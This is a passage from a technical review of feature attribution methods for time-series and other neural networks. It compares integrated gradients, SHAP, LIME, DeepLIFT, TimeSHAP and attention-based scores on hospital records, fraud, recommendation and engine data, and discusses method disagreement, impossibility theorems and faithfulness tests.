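A developer can check the software by repeating the subtraction test, which needs an LSTM with only 17 trainable parameters. If the scores for the second number do not fall as that number rises, the method or its implementation mishandles the gates. Arras and colleagues consider the test necessary but not sufficient. The results with more memory cells suggest repeating it on an LSTM as large as the one being explained.

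## Recurrent networks and transformers trained on hospital records

The LSTMs in the addition and subtraction tests read at most 14 steps, but a patient's hospital record can contain hundreds of diagnosis codes and laboratory results, recorded at irregular intervals. Fan and colleagues tested attribution methods on such records from MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible health record collection. The three prediction tasks were death (137,778 patients), length of stay (220,853 samples), and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes (179,945 samples).

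They trained three networks for each of the three tasks, making nine network-task pairs. The networks are StageNet, a recurrent network designed to predict health risks; StageAttn, which adds an attention layer to StageNet; and a transformer.

The comparison included LIME with 200 altered copies per prediction, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients with 50 steps, DeepLIFT and two methods designed for attention layers (gradient-weighted attention and GIM). Random scores served as a control. The comparison left out Grad-CAM because it cannot locate the evidence in a purely recurrent network. LIME and KernelSHAP are slow, so the researchers explained only about 1,000 randomly chosen samples.

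They measured faithfulness by comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in the prediction when the top features are removed, and sufficiency is the average drop when only those features are kept. PyHealth, the toolkit that contains their code, averages over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of features by default. The head-to-head comparison combined the two measures as comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency), so a comprehensiveness of 0.30 and a sufficiency of 0.10 give a score of 0.27.

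The table shows the number of pairs in which the method in each row beat the method in each column. Gradient-weighted attention has only six pairs because StageNet has no attention layer.

| Method | Integrated gradients | KernelSHAP | LIME | DeepLIFT | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | – | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
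| KernelSHAP | 2 of 9 | – | 7 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| GIM | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 | – | 6 of 9 |
| LIME | 0 of 9 | 2 of 9 | – | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

Some of these margins are too small to be strong evidence. If each pair were a coin toss, a method would have a 34 per cent chance of winning at least four of six, so the lead of gradient-weighted attention over integrated gradients could easily be luck. The chance of winning nine of nine would be only 0.2 per cent. The pairs share data and models, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

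The transformer that predicted length of stay was also a poor model, correct only 24 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for StageNet. It was the only one of the nine models on which gradient-weighted attention did worse than LIME, KernelSHAP and DeepLIFT.

### Gradient-weighted attention

Plain attention weights are unreliable as scores because a network can give a token a large weight without the token affecting the prediction. Chefer, Gur and Wolf proposed a correction in 2021, which weights attention by its gradient. PyHealth computes it in five steps:

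1. Run the network and store the attention weights of every layer. A layer usually has several sets of weights, called heads.
2. Calculate the gradient of the output with respect to every attention weight.
3. Multiply each weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero and average over the heads. The result is a matrix Ā for each layer, with one row for each token that receives information and one column for each token that supplies it.
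4. Start with a matrix R that has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that each token represents only itself. For each layer in turn, replace R with R + Ā · R.
5. Read the scores from the row of R for the token on which the network bases its prediction.

Suppose a network has one attention layer with one head, and a separate output token collects information from three hospital visits.

| Visit | Attention weight | Gradient | Product | Score |
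|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 | 0 |

Plain attention would rank visit 1 first, although a small change in its weight has no effect on the output. Step 4 adds indirect routes. If an earlier layer's Ā had a value of 0.5 for information passing from visit 1 to visit 2, visit 1 would get a score of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

The calculation needs only one forward and one backward pass, and Fan and colleagues found it about 15 times faster than integrated gradients. However, the scores do not satisfy completeness and do not show evidence against the prediction. In the example, visit 3 lowers the output but gets the same score as visit 1.

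The scores can also be too coarse for a doctor. When a visit contains several codes, the attention layer scores the whole visit and PyHealth copies that score to all its codes, so the doctor learns which visit mattered but not which diagnosis. The copying may even help attention scores in the deletion test, because the test then removes whole visits, while the top codes from other methods may be scattered over many visits. If the attention layer comes after a recurrent layer, a visit's score can also include evidence from earlier visits, because the hidden state carries it forward.

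Fan and colleagues suggest adding attention layers to recurrent networks to make them easier to explain, since StageAttn predicted about as well as StageNet. The two models performed similarly for mortality and length of stay. For ketoacidosis, the F1 score fell from 0.17 to 0.06, although the area under the precision-recall curve, which does not depend on a decision threshold, barely changed.

### How the settings affect the ranking

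LIME was unlikely to do well with 200 altered copies, because a long record can have more than 200 entries to score. The standard LIME software generates 5,000 copies by default for tabular data. KernelSHAP took almost five times as long as LIME in this study, which suggests that it used more copies. That may partly explain why it did better.

More copies would probably improve LIME's scores, but using 5,000 would take about 25 times as long. The study is therefore good evidence that LIME is a poor choice when time is short, but weak evidence about how faithful LIME can be with enough copies.

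The scoring may favour integrated gradients. By default, PyHealth removes a feature by setting it to zero. Its baseline for integrated gradients is close to zero for measurements and an "unknown" token for codes, so the method explains the difference from nearly the same blank record that the deletion test moves towards. But this can't be the main reason integrated gradients did well, because DeepLIFT did badly with the same default baseline and gradient-weighted attention did well without one.

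Zero may also be an unrealistic replacement because no living patient has a blood sodium level of zero, although the software may have rescaled the measurements. PyHealth can instead use the average value or add random noise, and a ranking would be more convincing if it stayed the same under all three options.

The combined score is also flawed, because when comprehensiveness is negative, worse sufficiency brings the product closer to zero and so improves the score. This could only affect methods for which removing the top features doesn't lower the prediction on average, so it matters most near the bottom of the ranking.

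### Running times and TimeSHAP

Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 mortality predictions would take 300 hours with KernelSHAP and 64 hours with LIME. They found integrated gradients 36 per cent faster than LIME, so it would take roughly 41 hours, while gradient-weighted attention would take about three. They call KernelSHAP and LIME computationally infeasible for this kind of data and advise against using them.

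"Infeasible" is too strong for many uses. Three hundred hours is less than eight seconds per patient, which is fast enough when a doctor asks about one prediction. Ten machines could process all the patients in 30 hours, and a global summary can use a sample of them. Computing time is a more serious obstacle if a hospital wants to explain every prediction again whenever a record changes.

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) adapts KernelSHAP to sequences and reduces the computation by grouping old events that hardly affect the prediction. It starts at the end of a sequence and moves backwards one event at a time. At each point, it treats all the older events as one feature and all the more recent ones as another, then computes their exact Shapley values from four predictions. Once the older block's value is close enough to zero, TimeSHAP keeps that block as a single feature and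 scores each recent event separately.

For example, if the oldest 53 of 60 events form a block, only eight features remain. They have 256 coalitions, compared with about 10¹⁸ for 60 separate events.

Bento and colleagues tested this on a GRU that detects when a criminal has taken over a bank account. Grouping with a threshold of 0.025 for the older block reduced the median sequence from 138.5 events to 14. The share of sequences short enough for exact Shapley values, with a limit of 32,000 coalitions, rose from 10 to 58 per cent. Over ten runs, the standard deviation of the scores fell from 1.71 to 0.98 times their mean, so the variation was still large.

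Grouping can also hide events that matter. If one old event raises the prediction by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, the block's total is zero and TimeSHAP scores neither event separately.

On average, the latest event accounted for 41 per cent of the fraud score and earlier events for the rest. In one flagged sequence of 286 events, the latest transaction contributed almost nothing, while a change to the account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48 of the total score of 0.84. Explaining only the latest transaction would have missed this change. A login and several transactions followed it, a pattern that fraud analysts already associated with stolen accounts.

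The client's age was also among the most influential features. This gave Bento and colleagues a reason to check whether the model was unfair, though it did not prove unfairness, because older people are more often victims of this kind of fraud. A later audit found more false alarms for older clients. Two other features always scored zero, and their values never changed in the raw data.

Escudero-Arnanz, Soguero-Ruiz and colleagues (2024) later adapted the method to irregular intensive-care records in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition*. They used it on a GRU that predicts infections with drug-resistant bacteria, and it identified earlier cultures and patterns of antibiotic use as important.

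TimeSHAP can be faster than integrated gradients. *NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) compared the two on MOMENT, a large pretrained forecasting model. The pass rate in the table is the share of 72 forecast steps for which replacing the top-ranked past values changed the forecast clearly more than replacing random or low-ranked ones.

| Data | TimeSHAP, seconds | Integrated gradients, seconds | TimeSHAP, pass rate | Integrated gradients, pass rate |
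|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power equipment | 20 | 52 | 99% | 84% |
| Exchange rates | 31 | 54 | 68% | 84% |
| Influenza | 159 | 232 | 44% | 76% |
| Weather | 133 | 259 | 65% | 49% |

A likely reason TimeSHAP is faster is that the model makes 72 forecasts. One forward pass gives all 72 for an altered input, whereas integrated gradients needs separate gradients for each forecast it explains. TimeSHAP would not have this advantage with a mortality model, which has only one output.

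Neither integrated gradients nor TimeSHAP was consistently more faithful. On exchange rates, integrated gradients had the higher pass rate, but removing TimeSHAP's top-ranked values step by step changed the forecasts more.

### Why DeepLIFT fails on attention layers

On the hospital records, DeepLIFT beat random scores on all three tasks with StageNet, but on only three of the six model-task pairs with attention layers. Fan and colleagues suspect that attention self-repair causes the weaker results. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes this effect in language models.

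An attention layer computes a raw score for each token and uses the softmax function to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose two tokens have weights of 0.5 each and both supply the value 1, while a third has a weight of almost zero and supplies 0, so the output is 1. Removing one of the first two tokens gives the other nearly all the weight, and the output stays at 1. The output changes only if both are removed, which is the same saturation problem that affects occlusion.

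The formula for the gradient shows why gradients fail here too. If s(j) is the weight of token j, a(j) is its raw score and g(j) is the gradient of the output z with respect to s(j), then

∂z/∂a(j) = s(j) · Σk s(k) · [g(j) − g(k)]

When all the tokens with large weights have the same effect on the output, the differences in the brackets are zero for those tokens, and the other terms are tiny because their weights are tiny. The gradient is therefore almost zero, even for raw scores that matter.

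Self-repair alone can't explain DeepLIFT's failures, because integrated gradients calculates gradients through the same softmax and did well on the same networks. PyHealth's implementation of DeepLIFT may be another cause, since it has rules for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh but uses ordinary gradients for everything else, including the multiplications in attention layers.

Edin and colleagues give an example of the resulting error. An attention layer computes its raw scores by multiplying a query by a key, and both can depend on the same input. If the input is 3, the query is 4 × 3 = 12 and the key is 5 × 3 = 15, so their product is 180. With a baseline of zero, the input's contribution should also be 180. But the gradient at the input is 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120, and multiplying it by 3 gives 360, twice the correct amount. Integrated gradients gives the correct answer because it uses the average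 gradient along the path from the baseline to the input. The gradient grows steadily from 0 to 120, so its average is 60, and 3 × 60 = 180.

A completeness check would normally reveal this error, but PyHealth enforces completeness as the last step of its DeepLIFT calculation, so the scores can add up correctly even if the split between features is wrong.

GIM is designed to correct both problems. During the backward pass, it halves the gradient at multiplications of this kind, treats the scaling factors in normalisation layers as constants and evens out the softmax weights. Edin and colleagues found it more faithful than earlier gradient methods on several language models. On the hospital records, it did worse than random scores in two of nine pairs, and Fan and colleagues suggest that its benefits may appear only in much larger transformers.

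### Networks that recommend videos and films

DeepLIFT did much better in a study of recommendation systems. In *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation*, Pandey, Katariya and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict whether a user would watch a short video for at least 18 seconds, or which film they would choose next. The attribution methods scored each item in the user's history.

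To avoid testing a network on inputs unlike its training data, they trained a second copy with 5 per cent of the items hidden at random. They then hid items from this copy, 5 per cent at a time, and calculated the correlation between the items' scores and the predictions. Hiding important items should lower the prediction most, so the best possible result is −1. The table gives the results for a convolutional network, by length of history.

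| Method | 100 videos | 1,000 videos | 200 films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.97 | −0.91 | −0.95 |
| DeepLIFT | −0.98 | −0.93 | −0.80 |
| KernelSHAP | −0.98 | −0.82 | −0.87 |
| LIME | −0.58 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.02 |

These results are consistent with those on hospital records. Pandey and colleagues also trained transformers but explained them only with attention-based methods, so DeepLIFT's good results come from a network without attention layers. DeepLIFT has usually done well on such networks. Integrated gradients again did well, and LIME was again much less reliable.

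LIME's low rank may again come partly from its settings. Pandey and colleagues do not report how many altered copies they used for LIME or KernelSHAP. They used the software library Captum, whose *KernelShap* draws only 25 by default, far too few for 1,000 videos. KernelSHAP could still have performed well with so few because the measure averages predictions over the whole test set, which can cancel much of the noise in individual explanations.

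Gradient-weighted attention was less dependable on long histories. In a plain transformer, a variant of the method scored −0.83 for 100 videos but −0.31 for 1,000. Pandey and colleagues attribute the decline to the softmax, which spreads its weights more evenly over longer sequences. This explains at most part of the decline, because the same variant scored −0.98 and −0.92 on two other transformers with 1,000 videos. Anyone using it on long hospital records should first run a deletion test on records of that length.

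### Jet engines and repeated training

Testing one network's scores on another assumes that both rely on the same inputs. In *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found this only partly true. They trained LSTMs on simulated jet engine sensor readings to predict how many operating cycles remain before failure. When they trained a second LSTM from a different random start, the rank correlation between the two networks' maps was 0.63 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for occlusion.

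Adding a little noise to the readings changed the maps much less, with a correlation of about 0.98 between the maps before and after. The disagreement between training runs may reflect a real difference between the networks, since two networks can learn to use different sensors and predict about equally well. Both explanations can then be faithful, but an engineer should not treat either as a diagnosis of the engine.

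Integrated gradients and occlusion were about equally faithful on engines that ran under one set of operating conditions. Setting the 20 per cent of readings with the highest scores to zero moved the prediction by 36 cycles with integrated gradients and 35 with occlusion. On two harder datasets with six operating conditions, occlusion moved the prediction more, by 61 cycles against 42 and by 52 against 35. Deletion tests favour occlusion, and Nguyen and colleagues used only 20 engines from each of the harder datasets. Still, the lead integrated gradients had in the hospital study may be less secure than it appears, because that study did not include occlusion.

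Plain attention weights from a transformer moved the prediction by only 13 cycles, although they were just as stable under noise. They also gave every sensor the same score at a given time, so they could not show which sensor mattered.

### Global explanations of time-series models

Averaging local scores helped uncover the fraud model's problem with older clients, but *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that the usual scores cannot faithfully explain a time-series model globally, because they mix direct effects with effects that pass through later values.

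Suppose a patient has two successive readings, x1 and x2, and the second depends on the first. Model A predicts β·x2, while model B predicts β·x2 + γ·x1. Model C predicts β·x2 + γ·(x2 − δ·x1), but x2 always equals δ·x1 in its data, so the expression in brackets is zero and model C makes the same predictions as model A on all real data. According to the paper, a faithful method should give x1 a score of zero for models A and C, but not for model B.

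| Method | Score of x1, model A | Score of x1, model B | Score of x1, model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The zeros for model A conflict with the paper's proof sketch, which concludes that SHAP must give x1 a nonzero score there. That conclusion holds for conditional replacement, but independent replacement always gives a score of zero to an input the model ignores.

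For model C, the first three methods give x1 a score because they use combinations of readings that never occur in the data. Whether this is a mistake depends on the purpose. If a faulty sensor broke the link between the readings, x1 would affect model C's predictions but not model A's, and a developer looking for weaknesses would want to know that. FIT and Dynamask, which replace missing values with ones that fit the rest of the series, avoid scoring x1 for model C. But they also give x1 little or no score for model B, where it has a real effect.

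The paper's definition of faithfulness also fails for model C. Under this definition, an input has no direct effect if the other inputs already determine the prediction. When x2 always equals δ·x1, each reading determines the other, so neither would have a direct effect, although the prediction depends on them.

The proposed remedy also averages local results, so averaging is not the source of the problem. The remedy would store a separate value for each combination of input variable, output variable and time lag, then average these values over many examples. The averages would show which earlier measurement affects which forecast, but positive and negative values could cancel out unless the remedy averaged absolute values, as SHAP summaries usually do.

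Averaging scores across hospital records also requires a common time scale. Bento and colleagues count events backwards from the prediction, so they average the scores for the latest event in each sequence, then for the one before it, and so on. For irregular records, hours before the prediction may be a better scale, since the previous visit could have been yesterday or five years ago.

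## When the methods disagree about the same prediction

Tests on thousands of hospital records can show which method is more faithful on average, but a user often has one prediction and two conflicting explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed.

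All but one of the respondents said that the sizes of the scores are not comparable across methods, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities. They instead checked whether the explanations had the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards the denial of a loan in one explanation and against denial in another.

Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. Suppose two methods explain the same predicted credit risk. One ranks the features as debts (+), income (−) and age (+), and the other ranks them as income (−), debts (+) and age (−).

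| Measure | What it calculates | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top features that appear in both lists | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that also have the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Correlation between the two rankings | 0.5 |
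| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 2/3 |

### How far six methods agreed

The study compared LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients, plain gradients, gradient times input and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the input. It did not include Grad-CAM or DeepLIFT. The tabular data covered 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven features each, and 1,000 German loan applicants, with 20. An LSTM sorted news texts by topic, and ResNet-18 classified photographs.

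For a neural network that rated the defendants' risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on some predictions. Plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input consistently agreed with integrated gradients, but the two groups disagreed with each other. Random variation was probably not the main cause of the disagreement, because the researchers added samples until the scores barely changed, and KernelSHAP used all 128 feature coalitions for the defendants.

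Feature agreement overstates how consistent the methods are when a table has so few features. Any two top-five lists drawn from seven features share at least three, so the measure cannot fall below 0.6, and random rankings would average 0.71.

Agreement was worse on text, where the researchers compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of the average text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. This measure is strict, because moving the top word to the bottom of a list shifts every other word. But rank correlations were also modest, at 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods and 0.2 to 0.4 for KernelSHAP.

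On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP scored the same superpixels and agreed closely, with a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, was only 0.001. Agreement therefore depends on the number of parts being ranked as well as on the choice of method.

### How people chose between explanations

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations for the defendants' risk scores to 25 people, about half of them from industry. When the explanations conflicted, participants chose KernelSHAP 67 per cent of the time and gradient times input 7 per cent. Their most common reason was that one method had a better theory or a newer paper (33 per cent). Other reasons were that the explanation matched their intuition (32 per cent) and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23 per cent).

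Intuition is a poor guide when the purpose is to find faults, as the wolf detector's reliance on snow shows.

Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the conflicts, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper's figure of 86 per cent without a principled approach is therefore 12 of 14 people.

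### Different questions about the same prediction

Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. The function f(x1, x2) = x1 · x2 has the value 1 at (1, 1), and these are some of the scores it can get:

| Method | Baseline | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients or SHAP | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients or SHAP | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Occlusion | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |

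With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients follows the points (α, α). The gradient with respect to each input is the value of the other input, α, which averages 0.5. With the baseline (1, 0), x1 never changes, so it gets a score of 0. The gradient with respect to x2 is 1 all along the line, so x2 gets credit for the whole increase in the output.

Attributions computed with the first baseline explain how the output rose from 0 when both inputs were missing, and those computed with the second explain how it rose when x1 was already in place. Occlusion measures how much the output would fall if one input were removed. Someone who ran integrated gradients with one baseline and SHAP with the other would see the methods disagree, although here they agree whenever the baseline is the same.

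The split between the gradient methods in Krishna's study has a similar cause. For the model 2·x1 + x2 at (1, 10), the gradients are 2 and 1, so a small change in x1 affects the output more than the same change in x2. Gradient times input gives 2 and 10, because x2 contributes 10 of the output's 12. Both results are correct, but they rank the inputs in opposite orders.

Sarpong and Commey therefore suggest checking that two methods explain the same output, score the same parts of the input, and use the same baseline and definition of an absent feature before concluding that they disagree. They also suggest rerunning each method with more samples or integration steps to measure its approximation error. Any disagreement that remains comes from the methods themselves, as when integrated gradients and SHAP divide the credit for min(x1, x2) differently.

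### Approximations over different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, trace disagreement to the changes in the input that each method considers. They show that eight methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, all find the linear model g that best imitates the model f around an input x:

minimise over g: E[ loss(f, g, x, ξ) ]

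Here ξ is a random change to the input, E is the average over such changes, and the loss measures the mismatch between f and g. The range of changes is called the neighbourhood.

| Method | Neighbourhood | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Parts switched off, with more weight on copies close to the input | Predictions |
| KernelSHAP | Parts switched off, with most weight on nearly full and nearly empty coalitions | Predictions |
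| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | The whole input multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | The input plus random noise | Gradients |

From this, Han and colleagues derive a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the largest error that the best linear model makes anywhere in the input space. If an explanation fits f closely in one neighbourhood of x, its error is at least d in some other neighbourhood of x.

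To prove it, they find the input where the explanation is most wrong and use the line from x to that input as the second neighbourhood. The explanation's error at that input is at least d, the worst error of the best linear model. The proof assumes almost nothing about f, but if f is linear, d is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any error.

The theorem shows that no method is best for every kind of change a user might have in mind. It does not show that explanations fail close to x, because the second neighbourhood may extend far from it.

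In an experiment on a neural network that predicts life expectancy, the best methods for identifying features that did not matter depended on how the researchers altered the lowest-scored features. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best.

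For continuous data, Han and colleagues recommend methods such as SmoothGrad because they return the coefficients of a linear model. LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients instead return each coefficient multiplied by its input. This advice suits users who want to know how sensitive the model is to each input, rather than how much each input contributed to the prediction.

The theory covers SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients. It excludes DeepLIFT because DeepLIFT lacks implementation invariance, which any approximation of the function itself would have. Han and colleagues exclude Grad-CAM because its scores can be independent of the model, but that is hard to reconcile with its good results on networks with random weights. A better reason to exclude it is that Grad-CAM scores the cells of a feature map and does not approximate the model as a function of its input.

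### Identical scores for opposite behaviour

A user may want to know how a small change in one feature would affect the prediction, for instance whether a higher income would improve an applicant's chances. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients cannot reliably answer such questions. Three models with a single input show why, each explained at x = 1 against a baseline of 0.

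| Model | Value at 0 | Value at 1 | Score of x | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| min(2x, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | No change |
| min(3x, 2 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |

Completeness requires the score to equal the difference between the two values, so the score doesn't measure the slope at x = 1.

The theorem extends this to many inputs, for any method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. There are two further assumptions:

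- The feature can move in both directions from its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the user cares about.
- The models under consideration are flexible enough to behave in one way near the input and to bend into another shape further away. Networks of ReLUs usually are.

The proof starts with any behaviour near the input, then changes the model only far from the input until the feature's score equals any chosen number. A model whose output rises with the feature near the input can therefore have the same score as one whose output falls. If a rule based on the score classifies the first model as rising 80 per cent of the time, it also classifies the second as rising 80 per cent of the time, so its average accuracy across the two is 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

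This is a worst-case result because it requires the rule to work for every model in the class, so scores may still be informative about a typical trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used each method's scores to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

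Both questions concern small changes, which favours methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input. The version of LIME in this experiment also added small random noise to the features instead of switching them off, so its results are weak evidence of how the standard software performs.

The theorem is stated for SHAP and integrated gradients, but DeepLIFT's scores would also be misleading for the three models above, because completeness alone determines the score when there is only one input. The theorem does not apply to LIME and Grad-CAM because they do not satisfy completeness, but that does not make them reliable. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) similarly concludes that common local explanations are informative only if the user can assume that the model is simple or robust.

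Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the question directly. To find out whether a higher income would help an applicant, a lender can raise the income in the record and run the model again. They also calculate how many runs it takes to detect that a model is sensitive to a feature. If the output can change by at most L times the change in the input, n random trials within a distance δ detect an effect of size ε with a probability of at least

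1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials give a 92 per cent chance. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and ten features need roughly 20,000. Direct testing is therefore practical for checking a specific suspicion, such as a watermark on an X-ray, but not for searching every combination of pixels.

### Agreement without accuracy inside a language model

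Trusting several methods because they agree is risky, as a study from October 2026 shows. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) applied attribution methods to internal features of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

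They trained two small classifiers to judge the sentiment of film-review sentences from these features, and scored each feature's contribution to the classifiers' output. They then increased 116 features one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much its preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The table shows the rank correlations between these measured effects and the scores averaged over 2,000 sentences.

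| Classifier | Scores | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP and integrated gradients (identical) | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | The classifier's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |

The attribution scores were weakly related to the size of a feature's effect and had no statistically significant correlation with its direction. On the neural network, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed much better with one another than with these effects, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 between methods. Because methods may agree on a wrong answer, this weakens the case for the approach in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), which trains models so that attribution methods agree more.

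The design explains part of the poor result. The scores describe the classifiers, but the test measures GPT-2, so even a perfect explanation of a classifier could fail the test. Averaging the scores also removes most of the information about direction. For the linear classifier, a feature's average score is its weight times the difference between the feature's average value in the test sentences and in 100 background sentences. Both samples come from the same collection, so the sign of that difference is largely due to chance.

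Scores for individual sentences did slightly better. Among the features active in a sentence, the scores' correlation with the direction of the effect was 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for the neural network. These correlations are still too weak to rely on when deciding which feature to change.

### Can a faithfulness test settle the dispute?

Deletion tests of faithfulness may not show which of two conflicting explanations is better, because they run the model on inputs unlike those it was trained on. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect by replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with an average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5 per cent, so most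 of the drop came from the images' unfamiliar appearance rather than from lost information.

Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), is based on this finding. For each method, it removes the highest-scored pixels from every training and test image, trains a network from scratch and measures its accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy means the method's scores are better. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than removing pixels at random. Two methods that combine the scores from 15 noisy copies of each image did far better. The experiments required 540 modified sets of images, with five networks trained on each, so few users could repeat the test on their own models.

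ROAR avoids unfamiliar inputs, but it tests a retrained network instead of the one being explained. Suppose a network recognises cats by the left ear alone. Faithful scores would mark the left ear, but once that ear is removed, a retrained network could learn to use the right ear and be just as accurate. The faithful scores would then fail ROAR's test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are gone, and recommend removing several fractions of the pixels to detect this.

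Another flaw is that the shape of the removed area can itself reveal the class, as *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows. If a method marks a bird precisely, removing the marked area leaves a bird-shaped hole, from which a new network can learn to recognise birds. Accuracy then stays high, and the method scores poorly because it was precise. A newer test, ROAD, reduces this leak by filling the gaps with estimated values, and it needs no retraining. It is still used, for example in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026).

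Smooth maps also seem to score better under ROAR. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) used it on small photographs and found Grad-CAM among the best methods. With integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, accuracy did not fall until 70 per cent of the pixels were removed. Smoothing alone brought another method's result close to Grad-CAM's, probably because scattered missing pixels can be estimated from their neighbours but a whole missing region cannot. However, Grad-CAM came last of the five methods in the pixel-deletion test on ResNet-50 described earlier.

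Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which popular measures of faithfulness correlated only weakly with one another, and the method that ranked highest on one measure often came last on another. A deletion test can settle a disagreement between methods only if it removes features in a way that matches the change the user cares about. For a lender, replacing an applicant's debt with that of a typical approved applicant is more relevant than setting it to zero.

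Training a model to rely on a known cue avoids some of these problems. Bastings and colleagues add artificial shortcut words to training texts, check that the model relies on them, and then test whether an attribution method ranks them among the most important words. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) does something similar with images. These tests have a known right answer, but only for the kind of cue the researchers planted. A method that finds one conspicuous word may still miss an interaction between several ordinary ones.

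### What a study should report

Many disagreements are hard to investigate because a study omits its baseline or settings. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for any study that uses attribution scores. The right-hand column is based on their example, in which TreeSHAP explains a credit model.

| Item | What to report | Credit example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model and the output being explained | Boosted decision trees, probability of default |
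| 2 | What counts as a feature, and any processing before display | 14 columns of the credit data |
| 3 | The baseline | 1,000 training records |
| 4 | The meaning of absence, or how the method alters inputs | Independent replacement |
| 5 | The path, or the way of choosing coalitions | Exact calculation from the trees |
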